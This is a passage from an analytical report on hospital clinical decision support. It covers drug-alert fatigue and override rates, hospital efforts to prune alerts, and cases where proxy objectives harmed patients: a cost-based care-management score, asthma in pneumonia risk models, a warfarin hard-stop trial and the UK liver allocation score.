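The formula also assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that each alert can be treated separately, and both assumptions often fail. A false alarm can make a clinician less likely to read the next alert, including a true one about another patient. The real value of *H* for one alert then depends on how many other alerts the hospital shows.

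### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see too many alerts pay less attention to them and can miss important ones, a problem called alert fatigue. The research in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009) began with complaints from doctors at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam, who admitted that they often confirmed orders without reading the warnings. It includes a 2006 review of 17 publications, in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts, though doctors overrode only about a quarter of warnings about serious overdoses.

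Override rates remain high. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 percent of the 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts they received between 2019 and 2021. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an override rate of 92 percent for 7,098 alerts at another hospital. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95 percent of 4.4 million alerts of all kinds. Those hospitals generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients.

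These rates don't show how often clinicians were wrong. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals and judged 68.2 percent appropriate. The inappropriate ones exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, in a system that already screened out many unimportant warnings, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. Still, the finding suggests that a hospital can have both too many alerts and too many bad overrides.

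Researchers disagree about what causes alert fatigue. It might be the number of alerts, with each one using up a little attention. Or clinicians might have learned that the alerts are usually wrong, in which case "distrust" would be a better word. *Reducing Interruptive Alert Burden Using Quality Improvement Methodology* (Chaparro, Hussain and colleagues, 2020) raises this second possibility, citing an experiment in which people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were reliable. Clinicians can also come to override alerts out of habit, without making a decision, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes.

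How a hospital should tune its alerts depends on why clinicians ignore them. If there are too many alerts, removing almost any of them should make clinicians more likely to respond to the rest. If clinicians ignore alerts out of distrust or habit, the hospital has to remove false alarms in particular, and clinicians may keep ignoring the remaining alerts for a long time afterward.

### The Brigham changes systems

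The Brigham ran into this problem when it replaced its record system. Over two decades, its pharmacists and physicians had built a list of drug interactions that focused on important pairs and sorted them into three tiers of severity. On May 31, 2015, the hospital moved to Epic and began using a widely sold commercial list with very little customization. The new list also had three tiers, but they contained different drug pairs and now differed from one another only in color, icon and label.

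| | The hospital's own system | Epic as the Brigham set it up |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe pairs | Hard stop | Box that the clinician could override |
| Medium pairs | Box, with a reason required to override | Box, with an optional reason |
| Least severe pairs | Message that didn't interrupt | Box, with an optional reason |
| Timing | On choosing the drug | On signing all the orders |
| Several alerts at once | A separate answer for each pair | One click could override them all |

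Researchers compared outpatient orders from the last six months of the old system with those from the first six months of the new one. Interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders. The researchers counted an alert as accepted if the clinician canceled the new drug or stopped the old one. Acceptance fell from 100 percent to 8.4 percent for the most severe alerts and from 29.3 percent to 7.5 percent for medium alerts.

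The fall from 100 percent is less informative than it looks, because the old system used a hard stop that doctors could not override even if they disagreed with the alert. The medium tier is a fairer comparison, since both systems let doctors override those alerts.

The researchers found that acceptance fell even for some pairs that appeared in both lists. Doctors may have overridden unimportant pairs among the commercial list's many additions, but that can't explain these declines. Acceptance for warfarin with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin fell from 31.7 percent to 17.9 percent. For citalopram, an antidepressant, with the stomach drug omeprazole, it fell from 29.6 percent to 8.9 percent.

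On March 1, 2016, a committee at the hospital's parent organization hid the least severe tier of interaction alerts because it suspected alert fatigue. This created a natural experiment, since the committee made the change for reasons other than research. Interruptive interaction alerts fell by 50.5 percent, but acceptance rose only from 9.1 to 12.7 percent for the most severe alerts and from 6.9 to 9.2 percent for medium ones.

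The researchers concluded that alert fatigue was real but that the workflow changes, above all the loss of strong tiers, probably did more damage. They relied partly on an earlier study by Paterno and colleagues, which, according to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, compared two hospitals with the same interaction-checking service. Clinicians accepted 100 percent of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34 percent at the hospital without them. The 100 percent again came from a hard stop, but clinicians also accepted more of the medium alerts with tiers, at 29 percent compared with 10 percent.

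Tiers are a plausible explanation, but the evidence doesn't isolate their effect. Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that may have differed in other ways. At the Brigham, the timing of alerts, the ability to dismiss several with one click, the rule about giving reasons and the drug list all changed on the same day, while everyone was learning new software.

Hiding the lowest tier was also a fairly weak test of alert fatigue. Warnings about doses, duplicates and allergies remained, so total medication alerts fell only from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders. Clinicians had also spent nine months learning to dismiss the alerts. The researchers acknowledged that if clinicians had stopped trusting them, reducing the volume might not have restored that trust.

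*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a similar attempt at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, which turned off all intermediate-severity interaction alerts in January 2014. The share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6 to 16.0 percent. For orders with a single alert, acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1 to 3.9 percent. However, doctors may have treated severe alerts exactly as before, because the earlier figure combined intermediate and severe alerts while the later one covered only severe alerts. Acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4 to 17.9 percent, though one would expect it to rise if fewer interruptions freed up attention.

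The Brigham case supports the idea that people with both kinds of expertise can make a better alerting system, since pharmacists and physicians had designed the one that clinicians heeded more. It also shows how much they depend on the software, because Epic could not then show interaction alerts as hard stops or as messages that didn't interrupt. The hospital therefore could not have rebuilt the old tiers by changing settings. It could have required a reason for each override but chose not to.

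When Khan and Schnipper conducted their interviews at the hospital in 2023 and 2024, most of its alerts had come in bundles from outside vendors, and it still didn't tier them by how critical they were. Staff met monthly to review alerts with very low acceptance, usually 1 percent or less, but had to persuade the committees that had requested those alerts to retire them. The hospital retired between zero and two alerts a month out of thousands.

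### Finding alerts to cut

Other hospitals have cut alerts much faster by starting with the most frequent ones. At Nationwide Children's Hospital in Columbus, Ohio, Chaparro and colleagues found that 25 of nearly 170 interruptive alerts produced 90 percent of the volume. As part of a wider project, a physician informatician and two Epic analysts took charge of all new alerts and changes to old ones. They looked at who received each alert, read the comments clinicians typed when overriding it, and searched for patients or clinicians with unusually many alerts.

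Many of the faults turned out to be simple. One alert appeared several hundred times for a single patient because it stopped only after a nurse completed certain documentation, and this requirement wasn't in the message. Radiologists received alerts meant for doctors treating the patient because the software classed both as physicians. A few clinicians in one specialty received nearly half of another alert's firings because it conflicted with the way they worked.

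Interruptive alerts fell 39 percent, from 7,250 a week to 4,400. Alerts per 1,000 hours that clinicians spent logged in also fell by more than 35 percent, so the drop wasn't just a result of quieter weeks.

Chaparro and colleagues also checked whether two of the alerts were useful. One prompted doctors to review a patient's tobacco history, and they did so just as often after the hospital switched it off. The other reminded them to sign admission orders within 24 hours, as regulations require. The team redesigned it, let consulting doctors dismiss it permanently and prevented it from reappearing within an hour. The share of orders signed on time then fell slightly. A hospital that counted only interruptions would have recorded both changes as successes and missed this decline.

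Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville invited clinicians to review its alerts through a program called Clickbusters, which ran for two rounds of about three months in 2020. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes how the 24 participants chose alerts from a list that scored each one for burden and complexity. They studied the alert's logic and history, asked the people who saw it most often for their opinions, checked the medical evidence and proposed changes. Participants earned points, and the leaders won gift cards and a golden computer mouse.

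They reviewed 84 alerts, about a fifth of the hospital's total. They turned off 10, modified 42 and left 32 alone. One prize went to a change that made an alert less forceful by replacing a box about high blood pressure in children with a small marker beside the reading.

McCoy and colleagues estimate that the program prevented 71,227 alerts a week, or about 15 percent of the total after adjusting for unrelated changes. Vanderbilt University Medical Center described these as interruptive alerts in an announcement, which can't be right, because clinicians received only 42,982 interruptive alerts a week before the program began. The other 445,000 or so weekly alerts didn't interrupt anyone's work. The program therefore reduced interruptions by much less than the announcement implied.

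More than half of the reduction, 40,813 alerts a week, came from switching off a single unnecessary alert about chronic care. A participating primary care physician who wasn't certified to build alerts identified it, and staff with the necessary access switched it off. In this case, the necessary clinical judgment and technical skill could come from different people, but the hospital needed a program to connect them. Its informaticians had spent about 120 hours preparing that program.

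### Twenty-four clinicians, twenty-four alerts

Van der Sijs and colleagues tested whether clinicians would agree on which alerts to remove at a hospital in Rotterdam, where doctors had complained about alerts for years. They selected 24 drug interaction alerts that doctors overrode more than ten times a month, which made up 72 percent of all interaction overrides. They then interviewed six people each from internal medicine, cardiology, surgery and the hospital pharmacy, and asked whether the hospital could safely switch off each alert for everyone, since the software couldn't switch it off for a single department.

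No alert received all 24 votes for removal. The highest total was 13, and only two others reached 12. These four alerts show how the votes divided:

| Drug combination | Internal medicine | Cardiology | Surgery | Pharmacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective beta-blocker and insulin | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| Potassium and a potassium-saving diuretic | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| Diuretic and an anti-inflammatory painkiller | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
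| Tacrolimus and a drug that slows its breakdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the doctors, including four of the six surgeons, didn't want to remove anything. One internist, who was wary of removals, told the interviewer, "I prefer having a bit too many alerts than too few".

The potassium alert explains some of the disagreement. Giving potassium with a diuretic that makes the body retain it can raise blood potassium to a dangerous level. Internists and cardiologists measure potassium routinely in their inpatients, so they would usually notice a rise without an alert. The surgeons admitted that they didn't measure it regularly, and they wanted to keep the alert. In the threshold formula, *B* is small on a medical ward and large on a surgical one, so a single setting for the whole hospital will be wrong for at least one of them.

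Some of the clinicians' reasons were less persuasive. They argued 33 times that an alert needed no action, although the Dutch national drug database classed all of these interactions as requiring action. They rarely mentioned which patients were at greatest risk. Their votes were unrelated to the official severity ratings, but they tended to favor removing the alerts that doctors overrode most often. On average, residents asked to remove more alerts than specialists did.

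van der Sijs concludes that switching alerts off across the hospital wasn't feasible and suggests studying removal by specialty. That has risks too, because experts make slips as well as errors of knowledge. In a British study that the thesis cites, 57 percent of prescribing errors happened when a doctor had the right plan but carried it out incorrectly, often while busy or after an interruption. A cardiologist who knows all about an interaction can still forget that the patient takes the other drug.

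These results don't contradict those from Ohio and Tennessee. The American teams found many alerts that were broken, reached the wrong people or asked for paperwork, while the Dutch researchers asked about interactions that a national panel had already judged to need action. Unanimity is also a very strict test, and a hospital that acted on a simple majority would have removed one of the 24. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes easier candidates for removal. The two alerts that doctors at one hospital disliked most concerned a pharmacy deadline and a reduced payment for prescriptions with seven or more drugs. The hospital removed the payment alert and another that merely told doctors they had chosen a powerful drug. After dealing with cases like these, a hospital is left with alerts that help some clinicians and annoy others.

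### Alert counts and patients

Most of this research measures alerts, but patients benefit only if an alert leads to action. Alert counts and acceptance rates are proxies for better care, and one can improve while the other gets worse.

At Brigham, the old system produced about 200 interruptive drug interaction alerts per 10,000 orders, and clinicians accepted 30.7 percent of them, or about 61. The new system produced about 1,100 per 10,000 orders, and clinicians accepted 6.2 percent, or about 68. The acceptance rate fell by four fifths, while the number of accepted alerts stayed about the same. This comparison is rough because the two systems logged orders differently, and the accepted alerts varied in importance. The old system blocked every order for the most dangerous drug pairs, while the new one let most of those orders through.

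At Bayview the acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but the number that clinicians accepted fell from 398 to 175 among orders with a single alert. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether the change did harm, because the lost acceptances had protected patients, or did good, because doctors had been giving up useful drugs over trivial warnings.

Doctors can also respond well to an alert that they override. A doctor may keep both drugs and order a blood test, which is often what the alert recommends, but the Brigham researchers counted only cancellations and discontinuations as acceptance. Overrides used to train a model would have the same ambiguity.

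A hospital that tuned only for these numbers could easily improve them without helping anyone. It could turn every remaining alert into a hard stop and report 100 percent acceptance, or delete rare warnings that clinicians usually override but that occasionally prevent a death. It could also make every alert passive, which would end the interruptions but might also make the alerts ineffective. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians were much more responsive to interruptive alerts about smoking than to passive ones, and recommended against disabling the interruptive ones. It suggested longer gaps before a postponed alert reappears, or a limit on how often it can appear in one visit.

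People in the same hospital may disagree about how to judge an alert. In Khan and Schnipper's study, administrators counted an alert as successful if it fired as designed, while clinicians wanted it to change treatment and improve patient outcomes. One member of the information systems staff considered a 20 percent acceptance rate very good.

There is much less evidence about effects on patients. McCoy and colleagues note that evaluations of decision support have not consistently shown better patient outcomes. Neither the Brigham researchers nor those at Bayview measured whether patients came to harm. The most encouraging result that van der Sijs cites comes from an American study, in which electronic ordering with decision support cut unintercepted serious medication errors by 86 percent. The hospital achieved this only after four and a half years of measuring errors and adjusting the system,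 which supports sustained tuning. But most medication errors don't injure anyone, and electronic orders also prevent mistakes by being legible.

According to the 2006 review, studies that followed patients after an override found adverse drug events in 2.3 to 6 percent of cases. One of those studies found preventable events in 0.8 percent of overrides, and another found none. These low rates are reassuring about individual overrides, but they make it hard to prove that tuning helps. To show by the usual statistical standards that it had reduced preventable events from 8 to 6 per 1,000 overrides, a hospital would have to review the charts behind nearly 30,000 overrides from before the change and as many from after it.

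## Proxy objectives that harm patients

Hospitals use alert counts and acceptance rates to judge systems already in use. A proxy can do more damage when it is the system's objective, because the system then applies it to every patient. Harmful optimization means that a system does well on its stated objective but leaves patients, or an identifiable group of them, worse off than a workable alternative would.

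The comparison with an alternative matters because few medical systems leave everyone worse off than they would be with no system. A program can help most of the people it reaches and still pass over those who need it most. The definition also covers deliberate harm, such as when a drug maker paid for an alert that encouraged opioid prescriptions, but everyone in the cases below seems to have meant well.

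Harmful optimization needs a different repair from a malfunction or drift. The Brigham's amiodarone reminder malfunctioned for new patients after the drug's code changed, and updating the code list would fix it. Drift comes from changes outside the software. For example, a model that predicts deaths from an infection becomes less accurate when a better treatment arrives, and its developers can refit it to recent records. Neither repair helps when the objective is wrong, because the software already matches its specification and refitting only makes the model better at predicting the wrong quantity.

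### Predicting cost to find illness

Many American health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier appointments. Health systems have limited places in these programs, so they buy algorithms that rank patients by risk. The developer of one widely used algorithm trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Cost was a reasonable first choice because sick people generally cost more to treat, insurers already have the figures, and the programs are partly meant to save money.

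Suppose such a program has one place left and two candidates. Patient A has five chronic conditions, good insurance and a clinic nearby. Patient B has six chronic conditions, works two jobs, lives far from a clinic and goes without some of the care that A receives.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 5 | 6 |
| Yearly cost per condition | $2,000 | $1,400 |
| Total cost next year | $10,000 | $8,400 |
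| Rank by cost | 1 | 2 |
| Rank by illness | 2 | 1 |

Even a model that predicts both costs to the dollar gives the place to A, who is less ill, so improving the model's accuracy cannot help B. B would need eight conditions to overtake A, since seven would cost only $9,800.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this pattern at a large academic hospital. They obtained algorithm scores, costs and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could compare how sick patients with the same score were. At the 97th percentile of risk, where the hospital automatically identified patients for its program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

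The algorithm didn't use race as an input. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year, largely because they had less access to care. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a developer who tested it only against its objective would have found nothing wrong.

To measure the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, though this reflects an ideal ranking that no real algorithm would match. For a more practical test, they trained new models on the same data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7 percent when it predicted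 active chronic conditions.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the findings came from one algorithm at one academic center. However, the manufacturer reproduced the main result in its own records of about 3.7 million insured patients, so the problem was not limited to that center. Other companies' algorithms might still behave differently. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a score that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent.

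The company had chosen the objective, and its customers accepted it when they bought the score. A research team that included physicians and an economist found the harm through a statistical audit and published its results six years after the earliest records it examined. Doctors at the hospital could partly correct the ranking by recommending patients below the automatic cutoff, but Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that this undid only a small part of the bias.

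*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this problem label bias, which occurs when developers train a model on a biased proxy instead of the outcome they want to predict. Its checklist includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A clinical informatician can ask a vendor that question without seeing any code.

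Collecting more data can make the ranking worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* derives a condition for leaving a piece of information out of a model. Developers should exclude the information if, given everything else in the model, it is associated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Ease of getting an appointment could meet this condition, because it raises a patient's costs but, if anything, makes the patient healthier. Adding it would improve the prediction of cost but push patient B further down the list.

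### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a project at several American institutions compared methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals hoped to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, where they would avoid hospital infections. Gregory Cooper and colleagues published results from the project in 1997. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project rejected its most accurate models.

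Those were neural networks, which achieved an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher predicted risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Another program was less accurate but produced readable if-then rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

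According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, "You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule." Explaining it, however, took medical knowledge. When the researchers raised it at the next project meeting, the doctors concluded that the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma such a serious risk in pneumonia that hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma immediately, often directly to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

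Suppose 100 such patients go to intensive care and six die, while 11 of every 100 other patients die. Had the doctors sent the 100 home, 25 would have died. The records supply one probability and the admission decision requires another:

- *P*(death | asthma, care as doctors gave it) = 6 percent
- *P*(death | asthma, sent home) = 25 percent

A model fitted to the records correctly estimates 6 percent. A hospital that used this estimate to choose whom to send home would withdraw the care that had kept the figure low. The model was built to predict deaths under existing practice, and the hospital would be using it to change that practice. More records of the same kind wouldn't reveal the 25 percent, and Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, notes that collecting the right data would be unethical. Researchers would have to send asthma patients home to see how many died.

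The team knew it could correct what the neural networks had learned about asthma, for example by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining the networks without asthma patients. It rejected the networks anyway because nobody could tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy was protective. The team preferred logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but stored it as a single number that anyone could find and change.

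Caruana and colleagues later showed that a readable model need not be less accurate. Their method adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from a few pairs of features:

*g*(*E*[*y*]) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *y* is the outcome, *g* converts its expected value to the scale on which the contributions add, and each *f*ⱼ is a curve that a clinician can inspect. On one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, the model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are hard to interpret.

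The curve for asthma again showed a lower risk, as did the curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same explanation. This suggests that deleting asthma before training would have been a poor solution, because a model could have learned part of the pattern from related features such as wheezing. Keeping asthma in the model is safer because people can see the pattern in its curve and edit it.

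Editing the model still requires a judgment that the data can't supply. Setting the contribution of asthma to zero treats the condition as irrelevant, which the doctors also thought was wrong. Making it positive requires someone to decide how dangerous asthma is. Researchers on the early project caught the problem before any hospital used the models, so no patient was harmed, but they caught it only because a less accurate program happened to produce a sentence people could read.

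### A block that worked

Brian Strom and colleagues ran a randomized trial at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia to test whether a stronger warning would stop doctors from prescribing warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together. The alert that the doctor correctly overrode was for the same two drugs. From August 2006 to February 2007, they assigned 1,981 clinicians either to usual practice or to a nearly hard stop, which blocked the order unless the clinician took further steps, usually calling the pharmacy.

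The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Penn Medicine reports that the clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs, 342 of which triggered the rule. By the researchers' measure the block succeeded, as clinicians gave the desired response in 57.2 percent of cases with the block and 13.5 percent without it.

After about six months, the university's institutional review board stopped the trial. Four patients in the group with the block had waited for a drug they needed promptly. Penn Medicine states that none of them was harmed. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "worked extremely well, but putting it in place actually hurt people". The accounts may differ only over whether a dangerous delay counts as harm when the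 patient recovers.

The software did what its designers specified. Like the ordinary warfarin alert, the block responded only to a pair of drug names, even though that combination is the best available choice for some patients. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is the standard treatment for a dangerous lung infection in people with weakened immune systems, and a doctor can give it to someone on warfarin by adjusting the dose and testing the blood more often.

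It is less clear that the block did more harm than good overall. Of the 194 blocked orders, 111 ended in the desired response, about 85 more than if clinicians had responded as the control group did. Assuming a dangerous delay is as bad as a serious bleed, the block was worthwhile if it prevented more than four such bleeds among those 85 cases, or about one in 21. The trial was far too small to test this. The figure of 85 probably exaggerates the benefit, since a pharmacist could have stopped some of the control group's orders after the ten minutes were up.

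The board could see that the design lacked a fast exception for urgent cases without settling that calculation. It acted quickly because the block was part of an experiment, in which researchers were comparing two groups and looking for adverse effects, and the board had the power to end the trial. A hospital that introduced the same block as a routine safety measure would have needed to arrange its own comparison group, monitoring for adverse effects, and a body with the power to stop it.

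### Who gets the next liver

The UK's system for offering livers to patients is harder to judge, because it has probably helped some patients and disadvantaged others. According to the British Liver Trust, a charity, the health service considered giving priority to the sickest patients (need), those who would live longest with the new liver (utility), or those whose lives the transplant would extend the most (benefit). It chose benefit, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* states the aim as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

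Since March 2018, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score has ranked most adults on the national list whenever a liver becomes available from a donor who died of a brain injury. Let *S*₁(*t*) be a patient's predicted chance of being alive *t* years after receiving the liver, and *S*₀(*t*) the chance without it. The score is the area between the two curves over five years:

benefit = ∫₀⁵ [*S*₁(*t*) − *S*₀(*t*)] d*t*

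The score is the number of days of life the patient is expected to gain within five years. It depends on seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient.

The formula gives no credit for life after the fifth year. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose five years because longer follow-up data weren't readily available. The limit has a large effect on younger patients. These were the score's median predictions for people assessed for a transplant in Edinburgh whose liver disease was equally severe by the usual measures:

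| Age | Days alive without a transplant | Days alive with one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–49 | 861 | 1,573 | 712 |
| 60 or over | 263 | 1,599 | 1,336 |

Almost everyone who receives a transplant comes close to the five-year maximum (1,826 days). Survival with a transplant therefore hardly distinguishes between patients, and the ranking depends mainly on how soon they would die without one. Narayanan and colleagues observe that a system designed to measure benefit ended up measuring mostly need. Choosing between those goals is a value judgment on which reasonable people differ, but the health service chose benefit, and the five-year limit undermines that goal.

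A longer horizon would help younger patients, though perhaps by less than their advocates expect. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* estimates a gain of 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 years for those aged 30 to 49, and 6.3 years for those aged 50 to 69. These estimates also cover only a fixed period, so they omit some of the years that a young patient might gain. They suggest that the twofold advantage of older patients comes largely from the five-year limit, and that removing it might make the groups roughly equal without ranking younger patients first.

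In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected that the limit underestimated the years younger patients would gain. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why the developers kept the limit at the launch or when they revised the score in 2022.

A *Financial Times* investigation made the issue public in November 2023. It centered on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who had learned of the score by accident. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant rejected this, replying that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three years, and another 285 through other routes. Those figures refute the claim that the score excluded the young entirely, but they don't show how long people waited. TechInformed's *Calls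 to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites BBC figures in which younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

People with liver cancer were at a disadvantage for another reason. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) report in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that the score rarely allocated livers to these patients in its first three years. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they had died or deteriorated. The researchers also added cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease, changing nothing else. The patients' chance of an offer fell because the score predicted that a small tumor would roughly double their survival without a transplant.

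Like the pneumonia models, the score had turned a pattern in past records into an absurd prediction about an individual. But a doctor couldn't have found this just by reading the model. The developers had fitted separate equations to patients with and without cancer, so no single number showed the effect of cancer. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways.

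In a comment under their essay, a reader cites a defense of the score by Raj and colleagues, who replied that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify giving some cancer patients lower priority, but it doesn't justify predicting that a tumor lengthens a patient's life.

The scheme's overall results give its designers a stronger defense. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, tested the score on past registrations not used to build it. They compared it with ranking by need alone and by utility alone, and chose it based on deaths on the waiting list and years of life. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer after joining the list, and survival after a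 transplant did not worsen.

Those improvements can't all be credited to the score, because the UK moved from regional to national offering at the same time. They may also have faded. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the range is weak evidence of whether the improvements lasted.

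NHS Blood and Transplant has corrected the score twice so far. In October 2022 it re-estimated the score's equations, which addressed the problem with cancer. In May 2023, after discussion among its clinical advisers, it set the factor for whether a patient was already in hospital to zero in the non-cancer equations, even though that factor had been statistically significant. This decision resembles an edit to the asthma curve, because people overruled a pattern that the data supported.

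A larger revision is under way. During a formal review in 2025, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organizations, asked for a longer time horizon and for the score to include quality of life. PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease often diagnosed in a patient's twenties or thirties, responded to the draft report in September. Its response suggests that the draft went further than the joint statement, recommending a simpler score based on need, with additional clinical factors and measures of quality of life. The score would no longer use age without adjustment, and patients would be able to appeal.

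The reviewers had thus moved toward a different goal instead of extending the horizon of the old one. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe appears to be the liver specialist who co-wrote the critical letter about cancer. Implementation could be slow. PSC Support cites a passage in the draft about adjustments to the scheme that experts had agreed on but nobody had put into effect in more than five years.

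### How people found the harm

| System | Who set the objective | What exposed the problem | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care-management score | A commercial developer | Comparison of scores with medical records | Published six years after the earliest records |
| Pneumonia models | A research project | A readable rule, which doctors explained | Before use |
| Warfarin block | Physicians and other researchers | Delays to four patients during a trial | About six months |
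| Liver score and age | Liver specialists and statisticians | A patient group's objection, then modeling | Three years before launch, then six years after it |
| Liver score and cancer | Liver specialists and statisticians | Outcome figures and simulated patients | Corrected after four and a half years |

Medical expertise didn't prevent these problems. Physicians helped design the warfarin block, and NHS Blood and Transplant's Liver Advisory Group produced the organisation's policy on allocating livers. Any liver specialist knows that a 30-year-old may live for decades after a transplant. The developers knew this and had received a written objection from patients, but they used the data they could get.

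Doctors can see some harms at the bedside more easily than others. Each delay in the warfarin trial happened to a particular patient at a particular time, and the treating doctor could see that the block had caused it. When a patient is passed over for a care program or a liver because of a score, there is no event for a doctor to report. The doctor may suspect, as Trivedi did, that a patient has waited too long, but proving it requires the scores and outcomes of people the doctor has never met.

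A statistical audit can supply that comparison, but only if someone thinks to make it. The care-management score passed the obvious test because it predicted cost accurately for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found the harm because they compared patients by illness instead. Attia and colleagues had to ask what would happen if the same patient also had cancer. Both analyses began with a clinical idea of what a sensible system would do.

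People with both clinical and data science skills did some of this work. Ziad Obermeyer trained as a physician and studies machine learning. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, co-wrote the letter on liver cancer, and his team built the web calculator that let Meredith see how much her age counted against her. Both were working as researchers, and neither case shows that a hospital's own informaticians would have found the problem. Published cases may understate what informaticians contribute, since one who talks a vendor out of a bad target before launch is unlikely to write a paper about it.

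The liver scheme also shows that a malfunction is much easier to notice than a flaw in the design. On September 11, 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change that affected which patients appeared on the liver list. NHS Blood and Transplant removed the change eight days later. The five-year limit had been in the score since the scheme's first day and worked as designed, and patients were still asking for its removal in 2025.

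## Training AI on clinicians' judgments

The liver score's designers wrote its objective as a formula, so a patient group could find the five-year limit and object to it. Developers can also build clinicians' judgment into a system without anyone writing the rule. They can give the system a reward function, which assigns a number to the results of its decisions, and let it search for the decisions that score highest. They can ask experts for a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a person or another model uses to grade an AI answer. They can also infer clinicians' preferences from which recommendations clinicians accepted and which they overrode.

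None of these methods requires experts to state a rule. This helps when experts don't follow the rule they would state, as with the Gothenburg cardiologists, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good result.

### A reward for survival

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Doctors give fluid through a drip to support blood pressure and, if that fails, add vasopressors, drugs that tighten blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40 percent of patients who reach that stage die in hospital, and experts disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors. A knowledge engineer would therefore have no agreed rule to write down.

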